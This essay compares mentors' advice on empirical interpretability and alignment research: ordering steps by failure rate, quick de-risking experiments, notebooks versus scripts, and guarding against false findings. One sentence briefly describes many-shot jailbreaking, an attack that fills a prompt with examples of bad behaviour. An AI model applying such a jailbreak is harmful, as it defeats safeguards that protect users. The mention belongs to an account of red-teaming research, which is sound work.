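Jacob Steinhardt gives a mathematical basis for the habit of looking for a quicker test in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018). He used to do the easy parts of a project first, then have to abandon the whole plan when he reached the hard part. He advises reducing uncertainty as fast as possible.

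Suppose a project needs two steps. Step A takes 1 hour and succeeds half the time. Step B takes 10 hours and succeeds 90 percent of the time. In interpretability, A might be checking whether a small model shows the behaviour at all, and B might be building a set of matched prompts and running the patching experiments. If the first step fails, the researcher skips the second. The average cost is

- A first: 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 hours
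- B first: 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 hours

In general, with success probabilities *p* and times *t*, A should come first when

$$t_A + p_A t_B < t_B + p_B t_A, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{1-p_A}{t_A} > \frac{1-p_B}{t_B}$$

Each side of the second inequality is a step's chance of failure divided by its length, here 0.5 and 0.01 per hour. With many steps, it's enough to sort them by this ratio, because swapping two neighbouring steps doesn't change the expected time spent on any other step. One therefore doesn't have to compare every possible order, which is the reason Steinhardt gives for calling the method impractical with many steps.

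The calculation assumes that a step reveals its failure only at the end. Steinhardt also gives a version in which failure can appear at any moment, at a constant rate of

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln p}{t}$$

The two versions can give different orders. In Steinhardt's example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while a hard one takes 4 hours and succeeds 40 percent of the time. The first version puts the easy task first, because that order takes 246 minutes on average and the reverse takes 252. The second puts the hard task first, because its failure rate is 0.23 per hour and the easy task's is 0.21. Six minutes hardly matters, and nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely. Steinhardt says his own numbers are made up and that he sorts chances of success into rough categories. The order of A and B is much more secure, because if the estimates for B are right,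 A should come first unless its chance of success is above 99 percent.

Often the order isn't free, since nobody can train a probe before collecting activations. Steinhardt's answer is to look for a cheap test of each step before carrying any of them out. For a large dataset, that could mean downloading a few thousand examples and reading some of them. Whether this pays depends on how uncertain the step is. Suppose a one-hour trial would reveal with certainty whether B will work, but none of the trial's work is reusable. With A first, the average cost is

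1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 6 hours,

the same as without the trial. If B had only a 50 percent chance of success, the trial would reduce the average from 6 hours to 4.

The arithmetic also assumes that the researcher can tell what has failed. Steinhardt points out that a failed experiment usually rules out one version of an idea and gives little evidence about the idea itself. In the Othello-GPT work, for example, the model did store the board linearly, and the first linear probes failed only because of the choice of labels. A researcher who had treated that hour's work as a failed step A would have abandoned a correct idea. Steinhardt therefore asks why something failed before deciding what else the failure rules out.

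### Where the mentors differ

Ethan Perez, who supervises alignment research at Anthropic and in MATS, cites Steinhardt's principle with approval. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, he lists what strong collaborators do well and gives each item a rough weight. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70 percent, including 45 percent for implementation speed. Directing the project counts for 20 percent and clear communication for 5 percent. Perez says the list is for experimental work on language models other than interpretability, so it doesn't describe what makes a good interpretability researcher.

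The length of a run explains most of the differences between Perez's advice and Nanda's. Perez wants frequent experiments to take no more than about 16 hours, so that a trainee can start one in the evening, read the result in the morning and write the next one during the day. To stay under that limit, he suggests using a smaller model or cutting the test set to 1,000 examples, or even 300. He also tells trainees to send 10 to 100 messages to a chat model before they fine-tune anything, and to leave reinforcement learning until last.

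A researcher who runs one experiment each night gets ten results in two working weeks, while a trainee of Nanda's might make several hundred plots in the same time. It makes no sense to give up after two uneventful hours if the only experiment is still running. Perez's trainees are supposed to work on other experiments while they wait.

*Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, by John Hughes and his former MATS mentor Perez, distinguishes a "de-risk mode", in which a researcher answers an urgent question in a notebook with minimal engineering, from an "extended project mode" with scripts, tests and code review. Perez does about 75 percent of his work in de-risk mode. He tested the idea behind many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of bad behaviour, in a notebook of about 50 lines.

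Nanda passed Hughes and Perez's guide on to his trainees, but commented below their post that not all of it applies to interpretability. Experiments in that field are often minutes or seconds apart, and almost the whole project may stay in de-risk mode.

The mentors all accept notebooks for early work but differ over when to leave them. Hughes and Perez recommend leaving notebooks once a project needs a lot of computing or several contributors, and say that doing so often exposes bugs from cells run out of order. Their example experiment folder still includes a notebook for analysis, after two numbered scripts that produce the data. Goodfire's preference for giving coding agents a live notebook also applies to early work.

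A mistake in a one-minute patching run wastes a minute if the researcher notices it, whereas the same mistake in an overnight run wastes a night, so tests before the run are worth more to Perez's trainees. Reusable helpers can be worth more to Nanda's trainees. A plotting function that takes three hours to write and saves five minutes per use must be used 36 times to make up the time spent writing it. Someone who plots every few minutes reaches that number within a day, but someone who makes one plot each morning needs 36 days.

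Advice differs more sharply on shared code. Hughes and Perez think that new researchers waste time because the field has no standard templates, so they published one repository of common tools and another of examples to copy. They also advise anyone who plans to release code to think about its structure at the start. In a 2022 guide, Nanda calls it a common mistake to spend days or weeks on infrastructure before the first experiment, and says that researchers often build better tools after doing the job the hacky way. Steinhardt says that building a tool early speeds up all the later work, but that its author will know better what it should do after some experience. A trainee who copies a working template avoids most of this early work, so the warning applies mainly to the people who write the template.

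Perez and Steinhardt also disagree about failure. Perez counts every experiment that people learn from as a win, even if the idea didn't work. Steinhardt thinks an unexplained failure teaches very little, and is less keen than most researchers on publishing negative results without an explanation. A commenter on Perez's guide goes further and thinks that ruling out abstract ideas in deep learning is hard and perhaps impossible. The commenter finds it easier to apply Michael Bernstein's advice to get out of a "swamp" by trying as many different approaches as possible per unit of time. Bernstein's advice is probably the better rule for a short interpretability project, because trying another approach often takes less time than proving that the last one was hopeless, but it is less suitable when each attempt takes all night.

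### Does speed produce false findings?

Anyone who makes enough plots will find patterns that mean nothing. Suppose a researcher makes 96 plots in a day, one every five minutes for eight hours, and four show a real effect. If 5 percent of the other 92 look interesting by chance, the researcher also gets about 4.6 false leads, which is more than half of the day's total.

Nanda recommends separating exploration from testing. Suppose the researcher tests every lead once on new data, with a test that passes 80 percent of real effects and 5 percent of chance patterns. On average, 3.2 real leads and 0.2 false ones pass, so only 7 percent of the leads that pass are false. The test needs new data because the false leads would look just as good a second time on the data that suggested them.

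A second test on new data won't catch a wrong hook point or a faulty metric, because the bug will give the same wrong answer again, so other controls are necessary. Nanda's guide mentions RMU, a method for making a model forget information. Its inventors thought it worked by finding a meaningful steering vector, but later work showed that a random vector did equally well, because adding any vector of that size broke the model. A random-vector control takes minutes, so working quickly is little reason to leave it out.

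In practice, Nanda says, researchers move back and forth between the two phases, often within minutes. The more approaches or settings someone tries, the better the best one will look by luck. The researcher in the steering example tried six strengths and kept the one with the highest ratings, so the rating from that run is probably too high. Only the later run, at a fixed strength on new prompts, gives a fair figure. Nanda is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false. He advises researchers to record which results came before a claim and which after, to include randomly chosen examples in a write-up, and to trust exciting results less than dull ones.

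Slow work has a similar problem, because a researcher who spends two weeks preparing one experiment has more reason to want it to succeed and less time left for controls. The objection to exploratory work applies mainly to people who publish what they found while exploring without testing it afterwards. Nobody seems to have measured how many new researchers do this.

### What the advice rests on

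Most of the evidence for these habits comes from mentors observing people they selected. Nanda estimates that the best researchers he has worked with get more than twice as much done as the good ones, and Perez thinks most people can do well on his criteria after 6 to 18 months of practice, but neither gives data. Both supervise trainees from programmes that accept few applicants, and Nanda chooses his by watching them do research. If quick workers are more likely to get in, a mentor will see many quick workers succeed whether or not speed helped them.

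Steinhardt reports that he went from making little progress in over a year to finishing one project every four months, though he notes that he changed other things at the same time. He still expects his readers to at least double their productivity, which is a lot to infer from one person's experience.

Hiring criteria are somewhat better evidence, because a bad hire hurts the employer. Nanda says that weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team at Google DeepMind turns down researchers who otherwise look promising. But by engineering he means the ability to work in a large codebase, which quick notebook projects hardly train. He also says that productivity is very hard to judge in an interview, so employers rely on finished public work and references. This is stronger support for his advice to write up projects than for any particular time limit.

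Time-use data would be more direct evidence. Nanda suggests that researchers record their time for a day or two and look for waste, and Hughes and Perez recommend an app for it, but neither guide reports results. Nanda's account of his 20 hours on Othello-GPT, about four of them spent on plotting, is one of the few public records, and he kept it for a project that succeeded. The MATS surveys covered careers, publications and what alumni valued, but not how they spent their days.

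Research on other fields gives only general support. *Exploit or Explore?* studied how scientific labs divide their resources and used simulations to estimate that their output and citations would have fallen substantially if they hadn't explored. It does not address whether one person should give up after two hours or ten.

Comparing a mentor's earlier and later trainees wouldn't settle the matter either, because the tools keep changing. Nanda noticed a striking improvement in his trainees over six months and credited much of it to better language models.

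A training programme could test the two-hour limit and the five-minute lists by randomly assigning half of its trainees to use them, then having scorers who don't know who used them rate everyone's projects. With the 32 candidates in the online phase of Nanda's MATS stream, 16 in each group, the test would reliably detect only a very large effect, of about one standard deviation in the scores. The test could detect smaller effects if each trainee did some short projects with the rules and some without, and the throwaway projects in Nanda's second stage are already the right length.
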